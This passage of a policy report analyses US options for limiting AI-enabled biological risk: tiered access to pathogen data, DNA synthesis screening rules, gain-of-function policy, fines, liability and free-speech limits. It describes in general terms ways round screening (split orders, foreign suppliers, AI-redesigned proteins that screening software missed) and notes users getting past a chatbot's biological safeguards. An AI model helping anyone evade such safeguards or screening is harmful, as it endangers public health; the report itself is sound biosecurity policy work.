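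A rule limited to federally funded research would be easier to introduce, because agencies can attach conditions to grants. Federal guidance already tells funded scientists to deposit data in repositories that are open but protect sensitive material, according to the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025). But such a rule would not cover a company that pays for its own virus research. Bloomfield and colleagues want the rules to cover everyone. If Congress is slow to act, they want the National Institutes of Health (NIH) to issue a first version for its grantees.

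They would apply the rules only to new data. Such a law would do nothing about the viral genomes that Evo 2's developers left out, since copies are already public, but it could still cover a large share of the data within a few years. If the total amount of data doubles every d years, the share produced after the law takes effect is, after t years:

1 − 2^(−t/d)

If, for illustration, the amount of biological data doubled every two years, half of it would be new after two years and three-quarters after four. This growth matters most if the new data is also more informative, as detailed measurements of viral traits might be.

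A statute would also have to define "new". NSCEB points out that combined datasets are often more valuable than their separate parts. Suppose a scientist gathers results from 200 published papers and puts them in one consistent format. Every number is already public, but the collection may be much better for training a model than the separate papers. Congress could cover large collections of this kind at the top levels only, because anyone patient enough could reassemble a small one.

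Researchers will also want to know how to apply and how long they will wait. The Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC 2026) proposes one standard federal data-use agreement, so that scientists don't have to negotiate a different contract for each database. Deadlines matter too, as the NIH's handling of human genetic data shows. Its committees can take months to decide on a request, scientists have complained that some decisions seem arbitrary, and appeals are difficult or impossible. Bloomfield and colleagues want a guaranteed response time and an appeal to an independent body, but don't suggest a number of days. A statute should set the deadline and specify what happens if officials miss it. Access to BDL-1 and BDL-2 data could then become automatic, while requests for data at the top levels could go straight to the board with a second deadline.

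*Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) raises doubts about the cost of hosting restricted data and whether academics have enough reason to cooperate. Bloomfield and colleagues propose that Congress fund a shared secure platform, with user fees helping to cover its running costs, so that small laboratories can comply.

### Two bills that widen access to data

NSCEB's *Congress Takes Steps to Make Biological Data a Strategic National Resource* (2026) lists four bills based on the commission's recommendations about biological data. Two would generate new data, by sequencing organisms on public lands and by setting up a network of cloud labs. The other two, the Web of Biological Data Act and the AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act, deal with how scientists format, store and share data. Their main purpose is to give scientists more usable data. Judd's *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy* (2026) says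 this data is highly siloed.

The U.S. Senate's *Web of Biological Data Act of 2026* would pay a national laboratory to build a single entry point for biological data, especially federally funded data. The laboratory would have two years to test a first version and five years to open a larger one to American researchers. The bill authorises $500 million over five years. Members of both parties introduced it in both chambers in June 2026.

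The U.S. Senate's *AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act* (2026) would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) two years to define what makes a biological dataset ready for AI. Agencies would then require qualifying research projects to produce data that meets the definition. The House sponsor is Jay Obernolte, the Republican co-author of the FRONTIER Act, according to NSCEB's *AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act of 2026* (2026).

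| | Bloomfield and colleagues' proposal | Web of Biological Data Act | AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data covered | New pathogen data, whoever paid for it | Data on or connected to the Web | Data from qualifying federally funded research |
| Levels of access | Five, with draft definitions | Required, but not defined | None |
| Who classifies data by risk | Scientists and committees, under the board's rules | Not stated | Nobody |
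| Deadline and appeal for researchers | Both | Neither | Neither |
| Main security measures | Identity checks, monitoring, secure research environments | Tiered safeguards, limits on some countries, outside assessments | Cybersecurity frameworks |

The Web of Biological Data Act would require tiered safeguards "to prevent misuse of data" and limit access for adversarial countries and for those that don't share their own data. The laboratory would have to get an outside "biannual" assessment of its security and report any weaknesses to Congress. The sponsors should clarify whether "biannual" means twice a year or every two years. At least one of the 12 members of the advisory board would have to be an expert in biosecurity research. Existing privacy rules would continue to apply.

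The bill does not mention pathogens or require anyone to keep dangerous data inside the system. A scientist could follow all of the Web's rules and still post the same dataset on a public website. Pannu urged Congress to advance the bill because of its access controls, but those controls would restrict access through only one route unless Congress also restricted publication elsewhere.

The standards bill has much weaker protections. NIST would write cybersecurity frameworks for agencies and funded researchers, and would set up a public database where agencies could publish AI-ready datasets. The bill doesn't require datasets to be checked for potential misuse before publication. NIST's director could decide that a dataset isn't AI-ready even though it meets the definition, and might use this power to exclude dangerous data, but the bill gives no criteria for doing so. The bill could therefore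 make hazardous data easier to train on. The sponsors could fix this by requiring agencies to classify pathogen data before publishing it.

### Objections from vaccine and surveillance researchers

Vaccine developers need data on dangerous viruses, and models trained without it may be less useful to them. The National Academies warn that leaving out large amounts of data has drawbacks, and mention vaccines that use a virus to carry genetic material into cells. They favour investing in data and monitoring its use rather than imposing broad restrictions, according to *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026).

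Bloomfield and colleagues reply that their controls are narrow and that legitimate researchers could still get access. This is a good answer for BDL-3 and BDL-4, but not for BDL-1, which would cover new sequences from any virus that infects people, animals or plants. A hospital sequencing this winter's influenza would need managed access for its data, and so would a plant scientist studying a tomato virus. Pannu described to Congress a much smaller set of data to control, such as comprehensive maps of how genetic changes affect the traits of pandemic pathogens. A bill could start with that data and leave ordinary sequences open, at least until better evidence shows that restricting them would help.

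People who track outbreaks also worry about restrictions, because they need to compare sequences from many laboratories within days, and other countries may share less if the United States restricts its own data. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant, ongoing outbreak. But sharing is often most useful before anyone knows an outbreak is significant, and data released during an outbreak would stay public after it ended.

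Congress could avoid much of this problem by permanently exempting sequences collected from patients, animals and wastewater. Laboratories could then report a new virus without waiting for an official to declare an emergency. Measurements of deliberately altered viruses would remain restricted, but the health secretary could release specific results to vaccine developers within a day if an outbreak required them.

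## Regulating laboratories and DNA orders as well as, or instead of, models

Limits on AI models and data stop working once someone has a copy. DNA is a physical product, so anyone who wants it has to buy it or make it. A legislature could therefore regulate DNA orders and laboratories, where a design becomes physical, instead of AI models.

### The case for acting at the physical step

ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* explains how synthesis screening works. The supplier compares the ordered sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and checks whether the customer looks suspicious. It then fills, delays or refuses the order.

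A screening law places no limits on software. It would affect a plant scientist who retrains Evo 2 only when she ordered DNA.

Screening also covers threats that involve no AI. In 2002, scientists made poliovirus from chemically synthesised DNA, and private groups started work on safeguards soon afterwards, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026). The case for screening therefore doesn't depend on how much chatbots help novices, which the laboratory evidence has not settled.

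A regulator would also have fewer organisations to watch. There are more than a thousand biological AI models, and many come from universities. DNA suppliers are businesses with equipment and customer accounts, and many of the larger ones already follow a common screening protocol through the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, which they formed in 2009.

Some suppliers want the government to regulate them. Gammack, who works in the industry, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening costs money, delays some orders and occasionally means turning away a sale. Like Pannu, he worries that companies that skip the checks will win the business.

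### Ways around a DNA supplier

Benchtop DNA synthesizers let laboratories make DNA without ordering it from an outside supplier. The law can require manufacturers to build screening into these machines, so that each one prints only the DNA that screening software has approved. This is easier for new machines than for those that laboratories already own.

Someone could also split a dangerous sequence among several orders that each look harmless. If the orders go to different suppliers, no single supplier's records will show the pattern. Detecting it before an attack would require comparing orders across companies, and drug developers would worry about exposing their unpublished designs. Without that comparison, records are mainly useful for deterring people and for tracing them afterwards.

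Foreign suppliers are harder to regulate. ChinaTalk reports that China has about 34 percent of the world's DNA synthesis providers, and warns that customers could send their orders to countries with looser rules. Congress can still influence companies abroad by making screening a condition of selling to Americans. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) argues that this could spread screening worldwide without a treaty, because suppliers want American customers. The condition would not affect suppliers that sell only to foreign buyers. ChinaTalk recommends that the United States bring up screening in its AI talks with China, because screening is fairly easy to verify and places little burden on AI developers.

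A state weapons program can make its own DNA, so screening DNA orders would hardly affect it. Screening also doesn't stop people from obtaining agents from nature or from a laboratory's stocks. Laboratory security, including the Select Agent Program's checks on staff, matters more in cases like the 2001 anthrax letters.

Even a successful screening system would let some dangerous orders through. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out Sentinel Bio's targets for 2030. More than 80 percent of companies would screen both orders and customers, and 90 percent of providers would correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If exactly 80 percent of companies screened and those companies caught a dangerous order nine times in ten, a supplier chosen at random would have a 72 percent chance (0.8 × 0.9) of catching it.

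If someone sent the order to three suppliers chosen at random, and their checks were independent, there would be about a 98 percent chance (1 − 0.28³) that at least one would catch it, but only about a 37 percent chance (0.72³) that all three would. Screening alone would therefore probably not stop the customer from getting the DNA, but if suppliers had to report the orders they caught, the authorities would almost certainly learn of the attempt.

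### AI-designed proteins and screening software

Screening software has mostly looked for sequences that resemble known dangerous ones. An AI model can redesign a protein so that its sequence looks different, though the protein may still do the same thing.

Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues used AI software to design more than 70,000 variants of 72 harmful proteins, then tested whether four programs that screen DNA orders would catch them (*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, *Science*, October 2025). The programs missed many of the variants. After an update, the programs caught on average about 97 percent of the variants that the researchers rated most likely to work.

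The study was done entirely on computers, so nobody knows how many of the variants would have been harmful. The update shows that suppliers can adapt quickly when researchers warn them privately. But all of the variants were based on known proteins, so the 97 percent figure is weak evidence about proteins with no known relative, and it could fall as design tools improve.

Federal standards have started to move away from relying on resemblance to known dangerous sequences. *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) describes a standard, due to take effect on October 13, 2026, under which suppliers were to catch sequences that are dangerous because of what they do. Less than two weeks before that date, the government had not issued the guidance it had promised on how to do so. Predicting harm from a sequence also remains difficult.

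### The July policy on dangerous research

Executive Order 14292, the 2025 order on biological research, led to two federal policies in 2026. The first, dated July 20, bars federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research (United States Government, 2026). This term covers work with a biological agent if the work could seriously harm society and seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes. These outcomes include making the agent spread more easily, changing which hosts it can infect, and bringing back an extinct agent.

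Work that only might lead to one of these outcomes can still get federal money. The scientist and a committee at their institution first assess the risks and benefits. A single independent board then makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days. If funded work turns out to be dangerous gain-of-function research, the scientist must stop immediately and tell the funding agency within 24 hours.

The policy prohibits purely computational work only when it involves an "entity of concern", such as an institution on a government list of foreign security risks. If no such entity were involved, the policy would not prohibit a university team with a federal grant from using an AI model to design an influenza virus that might infect a new host. If the team then proposed to make the virus, the policy would apply as if a person had designed it.

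The White House science office will convene a group of officials to monitor AI in biology. Officials have reasons not to go beyond monitoring. For example, Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the administration is also promoting AI in research through its Genesis Mission, which began in November 2025.

The July policy replaced a 2024 policy on "dual use research of concern" and pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. The older policy set out how institutions and agencies should review risky experiments, which could then go ahead with federal money. It encouraged, but did not require, institutions to review computational models that could help design dangerous agents. Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that the new policy moves away from a limited list of pathogens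 and considers the possible consequences of the research. This approach suits newly designed agents better.

The broader definition creates uncertainty because scientists now have to predict whether an experiment has a "substantial risk" of a bad outcome, and two committees could disagree. Vaccine researchers may need to study how a virus escapes immunity, which is close to one of the seven outcomes. The policy does not prohibit the development of essential medical products, but Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports concern among infectious disease experts that the policy could weaken preparations for future outbreaks. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) said in July that potentially dangerous projects it had already paused would stay paused until it set its own requirements.

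### The November policy on DNA orders

The second policy, which the White House issued on November 5, covers synthesis screening. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes how it works. Anyone who receives federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines only from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must do the following:

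- screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified;
- verify its customers;
- report flagged orders;
- keep records for at least eight years.

Benchtop machines must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

The policy replaces OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), which also directed federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that followed good screening practices. Under the old framework, suppliers largely vouched for their own screening. NIST will now test screeners and suppliers by trying to get dangerous orders past them. It will also maintain the list of dangerous sequences and the algorithm for identifying them, so companies will no longer each have to decide which sequences are dangerous.

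Under the new rules, NIH-funded scientists must use certified suppliers for DNA by July 13, 2027, and for benchtop machines by October 11, 2027, according to Harvard Medical School's *Regulatory and Policy Changes*. Until then, NIH's older requirements apply.

The policy does not bind private buyers. If a start-up with no federal money orders DNA from a company that sells only to private customers, neither has to follow it. Suppliers with both federally funded and private customers may decide to screen everyone, because running two systems is awkward, but the policy doesn't require it. NTI also points out that NIST's duties depend on available funding. The Congressional Research Service notes that the policy's requirements fall on suppliers and their customers, not necessarily on AI developers.

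### S. 3741 and the open letter

The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741) would extend screening to private buyers. Republican Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in January 2026, with Democrat Amy Klobuchar as co-sponsor. According to *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (Bergeson and Hutton, 2026), the Commerce Secretary would have to require suppliers to screen orders and customers, and NIST would run a "sandbox" for trying out new biosecurity tools and rules.

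The Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* says the bill would require every provider selling to US customers to screen orders, and would check compliance through audits and adversarial testing. The bill would therefore apply to a foreign company that ships to an American start-up, although inspecting that company would be difficult.

The bill would also give the White House 90 days to carry out a wider review of biosecurity law. In *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026 is a Major Step*, Evans, Lim and Jeffery (2026) support the review on behalf of the Federation of American Scientists, though they acknowledge that 90 days is ambitious. They say that the government has rarely evaluated its past biosecurity policies, and that some of those policies would not have prevented the incidents that led to them. The review could lead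 to a single office for biological risks.

Gammack backs the bill too. NTI wants to combine it with H.R. 10197, a bipartisan House bill. It wants the combined bill to give the Commerce Department one year to write binding rules and to require a review every two years. NIST would test screening software against AI-designed sequences. The two bills, like the AI bills, will lapse in January unless Congress passes them first.

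Congress could also expand an existing law. ARI's *Report Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) recommends clearer authority to regulate DNA synthesis and suggests adding it to the statutes behind the Select Agent Program as one option. That program already has inspectors and penalties, but it was designed for laboratories that hold dangerous agents, not for companies that ship thousands of harmless orders.

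In June 2026, an open letter organised by the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) and the Institute for Progress asked Congress to make screening and recordkeeping mandatory for nucleic acid synthesis. The signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and the Nobel laureate David Baker, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) adds that leaders of American DNA manufacturers also signed.

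GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) calls the evidence on AI and present-day biological threats "genuinely mixed". Its signatories argue that screening is worthwhile whatever one thinks of AI. They applaud the bills in Congress without endorsing a particular one, and suggest that states consider rules based on existing federal and industry guidelines. California has its own bill, AB 1864, but Gammack worries that suppliers and customers could easily get around a patchwork of state laws.

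Agreement among so many rivals is good evidence that screening is practical, but weaker evidence that it is enough. AI companies can support it at little cost because DNA suppliers would do most of the work. Large suppliers that already screen would gain from a rule that raises their competitors' costs. Hopkins lists regulatory capture, in which an industry gains too much influence over its regulator, as one risk of such a law. Having NIST set and run the tests, as the November policy does, should reduce that risk.

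### Extending research review to private and computer-only work

The July policy covers very little private research. A company that takes no federal money is only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures, though ignoring them may affect its chances of later funding. A university with federal money must report its privately funded gain-of-function research once a year but does not have to stop it. According to a footnote in the policy, stopping all such work in the United States would require a new statute. Officials are still exploring the options more than a year after the president asked for proposals.

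The argument for covering private laboratories is strong. A virus that escapes from a company is as dangerous as one that escapes from a university, and rules limited to federal grantees give researchers a reason to move risky work to laboratories the rules don't cover. The Select Agent Program already applies to private laboratories, so there is a precedent. A statute could also cover contract laboratories and cloud labs, which might otherwise do an experiment for a client whose own institution would not allow it.

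Computer-only research is a harder case. Suppose one group uses an AI model to work out which changes would help a virus escape immunity, and publishes the list. A second, privately funded group then makes the virus. The July policy would prohibit neither project. A review of the first group's plans could prevent publication.

But a review of all computational work that touches on the seven outcomes would cover a lot of ordinary science. Scientists who help choose the strains for each winter's influenza vaccine need to predict which variants will escape immunity, and a 90-day review could delay their advice until it is too late to use. Many review committees also know more about laboratory safety than about AI models, and someone working alone on a laptop has no committee.

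A narrower rule would avoid most of these drawbacks. Institutions could review computer-only projects that aim to produce a complete design for a more dangerous agent or to publish detailed instructions for one. Outbreak tracking and ordinary vaccine work would be exempt. If a project's main product is a model, the two-stage assessment for biological AI models would be a better check than a university committee, and the developer shouldn't have to undergo both.

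### Which threats each approach covers

| Threat | Rules on models | Synthesis screening | Laboratory and research rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| A novice uses a chatbot to try to make a known virus from ordered DNA | Help if the company hosts the model and its safeguards hold | Strong, if every supplier screens | Weak, since the person may work outside any institution |
| An expert uses a biological AI model to design a new agent | Help mainly before the weights are public | Partial, since the software may not recognise the design | Help if the expert works at a covered institution |
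| An insider takes a pathogen from a laboratory | Little effect | None | Strong |
| Someone collects an agent from nature | Can limit advice on using it | None | Make possession of listed agents illegal, but may not detect it |
| A legitimate experiment goes wrong | Little effect | Little effect | Strong |
| A state runs a weapons program | May deny it some advanced tools | Little effect | None |

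Rules on models would be a poor substitute for physical controls. They do nothing about insiders or laboratory accidents, and many capable biological models are already public.

Screening DNA orders and regulating laboratories could be enough on their own while AI models mainly help people with known agents, because suppliers can recognise those agents' sequences. These measures become less adequate as models get better at designing agents that resemble nothing in the screening databases. A supplier may then see only an unfamiliar sequence from a plausible customer, and restricting the model may be the better chance to prevent harm. A legislature would also need rules on models if the models gave substantial help with agents that people can obtain without ordering DNA.

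Congress could pass a screening law without waiting for evidence of either development, because the case for screening is much the same with or without AI and NIST is already writing the standards. Rules on models could then focus on the few whose designs or advice a DNA supplier would be unlikely to catch.

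## Penalties, liability and constitutional limits

A developer may well ignore a duty to test its model if skipping the tests is profitable. A law can help deter this with larger fines, better detection of violations, or a right for victims to sue. The law must also withstand challenges in court, where developers may argue that publishing a model is free speech.

### How large a fine has to be

Suppose an AI company has revenue of $30 billion a year, and each day's delay in releasing a new chatbot costs it $5 million in profit. Skipping a 30-day biological test would gain it $150 million. If officials have a one-in-four chance of finding out, a fine deters the company only if:

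chance of detection × fine > gain from the breach

The fine must therefore exceed $600 million. The table shows three types of fine applied to this company and to a university laboratory with an annual budget of $2 million.

| Type of fine | Fine for the company | Company's expected cost | Fine for the laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million, fixed | $1 million | $250,000 | Half a year's budget |
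| $1 million a day for 30 days | $30 million | $7.5 million | 15 years' budget |
| 3 percent of annual revenue or budget | $900 million | $225 million | $60,000 |

The percentage fine is the only one that would deter the company and the only one the laboratory could easily pay. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. The FRONTIER Act, the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, would allow up to $1 million for each day a violation continues. The expected cost of even a full year of those fines would be only about $91 million.

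The EU's maximum fine is 3 percent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a small organisation could be fined more than 3 percent of its turnover. None of these laws is likely to cover a small laboratory today, but a bill on biological AI models would. Its sponsors could cap fines at a percentage of turnover alone, or set a lower cap for universities and nonprofits.

Better detection can deter a company as much as a bigger fine can. If officials had a three-in-four chance of finding the breach, the expected cost of a year of daily fines would be about $274 million, more than the company would gain.

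### Reports, records and employees

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident once it had good reason to believe one had happened. It would have 24 hours to tell the police if someone was at imminent risk of death or serious injury. Theft of a model's weights would count as a critical safety incident even if nobody was hurt. But if users got past a chatbot's biological safeguards, as some of Anthropic's users did, that would probably not count unless harm followed. Congress could add serious safeguard failures to the definition. It could also reduce the penalty for companies that report promptly, since a company that expects punishment for every report has a reason not to look for problems.

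Officials also need evidence chosen by someone other than the company. The bill would give licensed evaluators access to the largest developers' staff, systems and unredacted records. At least every six months, an evaluator would send its report to the government and the company at the same time, so the company couldn't soften it first. The evaluator would also have to describe any limits on its access. A university laboratory could instead keep its test records and let CAISI inspect them, which would cost much less.

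Employees may know about a skipped test long before an evaluator does. The FRONTIER Act would let any member of the public report an incident confidentially, but it would not protect an employee whose company finds out and fires them. An earlier, larger draft did include whistleblower provisions, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Sherwood-Randall and colleagues list a separate Senate bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, that would prohibit retaliation and has sponsors from both parties. A failed Utah bill would have given whistleblowers a right to sue. For biological risks, a whistleblower law should protect disclosures to named officials and to Congress without encouraging anyone to post dangerous test results online.

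Personal responsibility gives executives a reason to care about a penalty that their company could easily afford. The FRONTIER Act allows prison sentences only for deliberately violating an emergency order. Lead evaluators must sign their reports and certify their accuracy, but no executive has to do the same for the company's own risk report. Requiring a named executive to sign it would make it harder for a company to blame a false statement on confusion between departments.

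### Suing the developer

Tort law lets people sue for harm that someone else caused. A victim usually has to show that the developer had a duty of care and broke it, and that the breach caused a real injury. No special federal statute applies these rules to AI, so state courts would decide most cases under ordinary state law. An appendix by Sherwood-Randall and colleagues describes two ways to clarify the developer's duty.

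Under a negligence standard, a developer must pay for harm its model causes if it failed to take reasonable care. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have applied this standard to models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 operations to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan before training, test the model, be able to shut it down, and put a senior person in charge of compliance. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues interpret the bill as presuming that a developer who skipped these steps was negligent, but allowing the developer to argue otherwise. Only the state's attorney general could have enforced the bill, though Sherwood-Randall and colleagues suggest that another law could let victims sue too.

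The second is strict liability, which makes the developer pay for harm even if it was careful. Owners of wild animals already face this rule, so someone whose tiger escapes must pay for the injuries it causes, however strong the cage was. Supporters argue that AI models are similarly unpredictable and that their safeguards reduce the danger without removing it. Strict liability would encourage companies to look for precautions that no regulator had thought of, but it could also lead universities to stop publishing useful models, because careful testing would be no defence.

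AI developers have also tried to use Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues think this defence is weak for biological AI models because the models generate new sequences themselves. They suggest that Congress state explicitly that Section 230 does not cover these models.

### Why lawsuits are a poor main safeguard

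Suppose a developer is worth $50 billion, and its model creates a 0.1 percent chance each year of an outbreak that does $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion a year. The developer can't lose more than it is worth, so its expected loss is at most $50 million a year. If victims could prove the model's role in only one case out of five, that loss would fall to $10 million. The developer would then have little financial reason to spend more than $10 million a year on a precaution worth up to $1 billion a year to everyone else. On the same assumptions, the university laboratory, with $2 million to lose, would have an expected loss of $400 a year.

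Proving the model's role could be very hard. The attacker may have used several models, a textbook and help from a colleague. A company that hosts its model may have records of the conversations, but the developer of an open-weight model has none. A developer could also argue that the attacker would have succeeded without its model. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, which found little measurable uplift, would support that argument for older models.

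Compulsory insurance would provide more money for victims, and an insurer might inspect a developer's safeguards before covering it. But insurers would struggle to set a price. The middle half of the outbreak estimates from Parry's forecasters ranged from 0.005 to 1 percent a year, which implies an expected annual payout of $500,000 to $100 million on a $10 billion policy. Congress faced a similar problem with nuclear power, and the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 combined private insurance with a limit on liability.

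Sherwood-Randall and colleagues conclude that lawsuits should not be the main way to prevent biological harm, because they come after the harm is done. They prefer safety standards before release and controls on who can use a model, with liability as an extra incentive. They also suggest strict civil penalties for hosts that fail to check users, similar to the penalties for violating financial sanctions. These seem more practical than strict liability for an attack, because officials would only have to prove that the host let in someone it should have refused.

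### Safe harbours

A safe harbour protects a developer from some or all liability if it meets a stated standard. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues recommend offering this protection to organisations that use independent audits, thorough adversarial testing and sequence-screening safeguards. A developer might then pay for tests that the law doesn't require, and a small laboratory would have a clear idea of what counts as careful enough.

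Opponents of safe harbours argue that nobody yet knows how much care is enough. Testers can miss a dangerous capability, and a standard written this year may not fit next year's models. A company that already has legal protection gains no further protection in court by taking more precautions, even if its own staff find a new danger. Companies would also lobby to keep the standard low, and the victims of a disaster could be left without compensation.

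The FRONTIER Act would give evaluators a similar protection. Victims could sue a licensed evaluator only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, and would need clear and convincing evidence. They couldn't demand the evaluator's documents until it had had a chance to ask the court to dismiss the case. Without some protection, few firms would risk bankruptcy to evaluate these models. But under the Act, an evaluator that was merely careless would owe its victims nothing, though it might lose its licence.

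A presumption against liability for developers that meet the current standard would be safer than immunity. Victims could still win by showing that the developer hid a bad result or ignored a known danger. The presumption could end whenever CAISI declared the standard out of date.

### Whether code and weights are speech

In the 1990s, federal rules required a licence to export encryption software. Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and argued that the rules violated his First Amendment right to free speech. In 1999, a federal appeals court agreed that his source code, the form that programmers write and read, was expressive. It did not extend this protection to object code, the form that computers run. Mark and Scher stress that the ruling was narrow and is not binding precedent.

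Two other appeals courts took account of what software does as well as what it expresses. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the court held that the First Amendment protects encryption source code, but that judges should consider the code's function when weighing the government's reasons for regulating it. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the court upheld limits on software that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech.

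Mark and Scher expect courts to protect the code used to train a model as speech, but not the model's weights. Engineers discuss training code with each other, whereas weights are billions of numbers that nobody reads one by one. If they are right, a limit on publishing weights is easier to defend in court than a limit on publishing code. A law might need both limits for a model that is cheap to train, such as RoseTTAFold.

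Scientists can fairly reply, at least for academic models, that they share weights so that others can check, criticise and extend their work, much as Bernstein wanted to share his program. Scientists made a similar argument when they protested about AlphaFold 3's missing code. A court might see the publication of a model like Evo 2 as part of a scientific argument, even though nobody can read the weights.

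### Licences, disclosure and secrecy

If a court decided that a model or dataset was speech, what the government had to show to defend a rule would depend on the type of rule. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are government rules or orders that stop speech before it happens instead of punishing it afterwards.

| Rule | What the government would probably have to show | Where the rule is most vulnerable |
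|---|---|---|
| Approval before a release | Clear criteria, a quick decision, access to a court, and evidence for any refusal | The developer has to prove that its model is safe |
| Duty to publish test results | A reasonable connection to public safety, if the required statements are factual | The company has to publish a disputed opinion |
| Ban on publishing data or research | Direct, immediate and irreparable harm | An attacker would still need several more steps |

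The conditions that approval rules must meet come from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship. They make an ordinary licence risky because it usually requires the developer to prove its case. The FRONTIER Act reduces this risk by putting the burden of proof on the Secretary of Commerce, but its delay before court review is a weakness. The exception for constitutional claims covers challenges to the law itself and to the Secretary's authority, but may not cover a claim that a particular order violates the right to free speech. Letting a judge review provisional orders early would therefore make the bill easier to defend and protect companies from mistakes.

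Disclosure duties are usually safer under the First Amendment because they add information without stopping anyone from speaking. In *Zauderer* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed a state to require factual, uncontroversial statements in advertising. A requirement to publish the number of testers and their qualifications fits that reasoning fairly well, although a test report is not an advertisement. A requirement to state how likely a model is to cause a catastrophe would be easier to challenge because experts disagree about that likelihood.

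Secrecy rules are the hardest to defend under the First Amendment. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the government failed to stop newspapers from publishing a classified history of the Vietnam War. In 1979, a federal judge barred *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after another newspaper published similar information. If someone still had to train a model, make the virus and release it, a virologist's data on an altered virus would be less immediately dangerous than a bomb design. Bloomfield's plan to control new pathogen data is therefore most open to challenge where it would stop a privately funded scientist from publishing her own results. Conditions on federal grants or on access to a government database should be easier to defend.

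### Whether approval rules can survive

Mark and Scher think a well-designed approval rule could survive even if a court treats models as speech. If the rule targets what a model does rather than the ideas it expresses, the government need only show that the rule is closely related to an important interest. Courts have upheld restrictions on software for making "ghost guns" on similar grounds.

If the rule singles out particular content, such as instructions for making a weapon, the government must meet a stricter test. It needs a compelling interest and a rule that restricts no more speech than necessary. Mark and Scher rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving listed terrorist groups "material support", even in the form of training in peaceful conflict resolution. The government did not have to prove that either group in the case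 was about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher argue that a dangerous open model could similarly help terrorists, so the government should not have to identify a specific plot.

The best reply is that *Holder* involved people who wanted to work directly with known terrorist groups, while a scientist who publishes a model makes it available to everyone, and almost all of its users are harmless. A test for biological danger also depends on the content of the model's output about pathogens, so a court may apply the stricter standard. The developer could then point to the mixed evidence of uplift and argue that screening DNA orders would prevent the same harm without restricting speech.

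That reply would be hard to answer if the government required approval for every large model, but it is less convincing against a short delay for one model that tests show gives substantial help with a capability of concern. The government would have an even stronger case if Congress had already required DNA screening and testers had shown that the model could help someone get around it. Biological AI models may also have a weaker claim to protection than chatbots, because their users mostly want a working molecule rather than a message.

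### One national rule or fifty

AI companies want a single national rule so that they can build one compliance system. Keith reports that Matt Schruers, who leads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), argues that conflicting state laws are hardest on small firms. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It also estimates that preempting state laws would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off by 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast notes that this figure rests on the group's own assumptions.

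The complaint about conflicting state laws is weaker for catastrophic risk, because the California, New York and Illinois laws on it are nearly identical. State lawmakers also point out that Congress has passed nothing to replace the state laws. In June, 203 state lawmakers signed a letter opposing a three-year freeze on state laws in the earlier House draft, warning that companies would use it to get state protections struck down in court (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the freeze would also have covered a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data. The FRONTIER Act's ban on state laws is narrower than the freeze but has no end date.

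A federal law can set a ceiling or a floor for state rules. Suppose it gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, and New York later requires a report within 24 hours. A ceiling would override New York's shorter deadline, while a floor would let it stand. Either would override California's 15-day deadline. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would set a ceiling for transparency, outside audits and incident reports. Trahan's November outline would change it to a floor.

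If Congress sets a weak standard, a federal floor protects people better because states can set stricter rules, but it leaves companies with different rules to follow. Courts would also have to decide which law is more protective when, for example, a state requires more frequent audits and the federal law requires more thorough ones.

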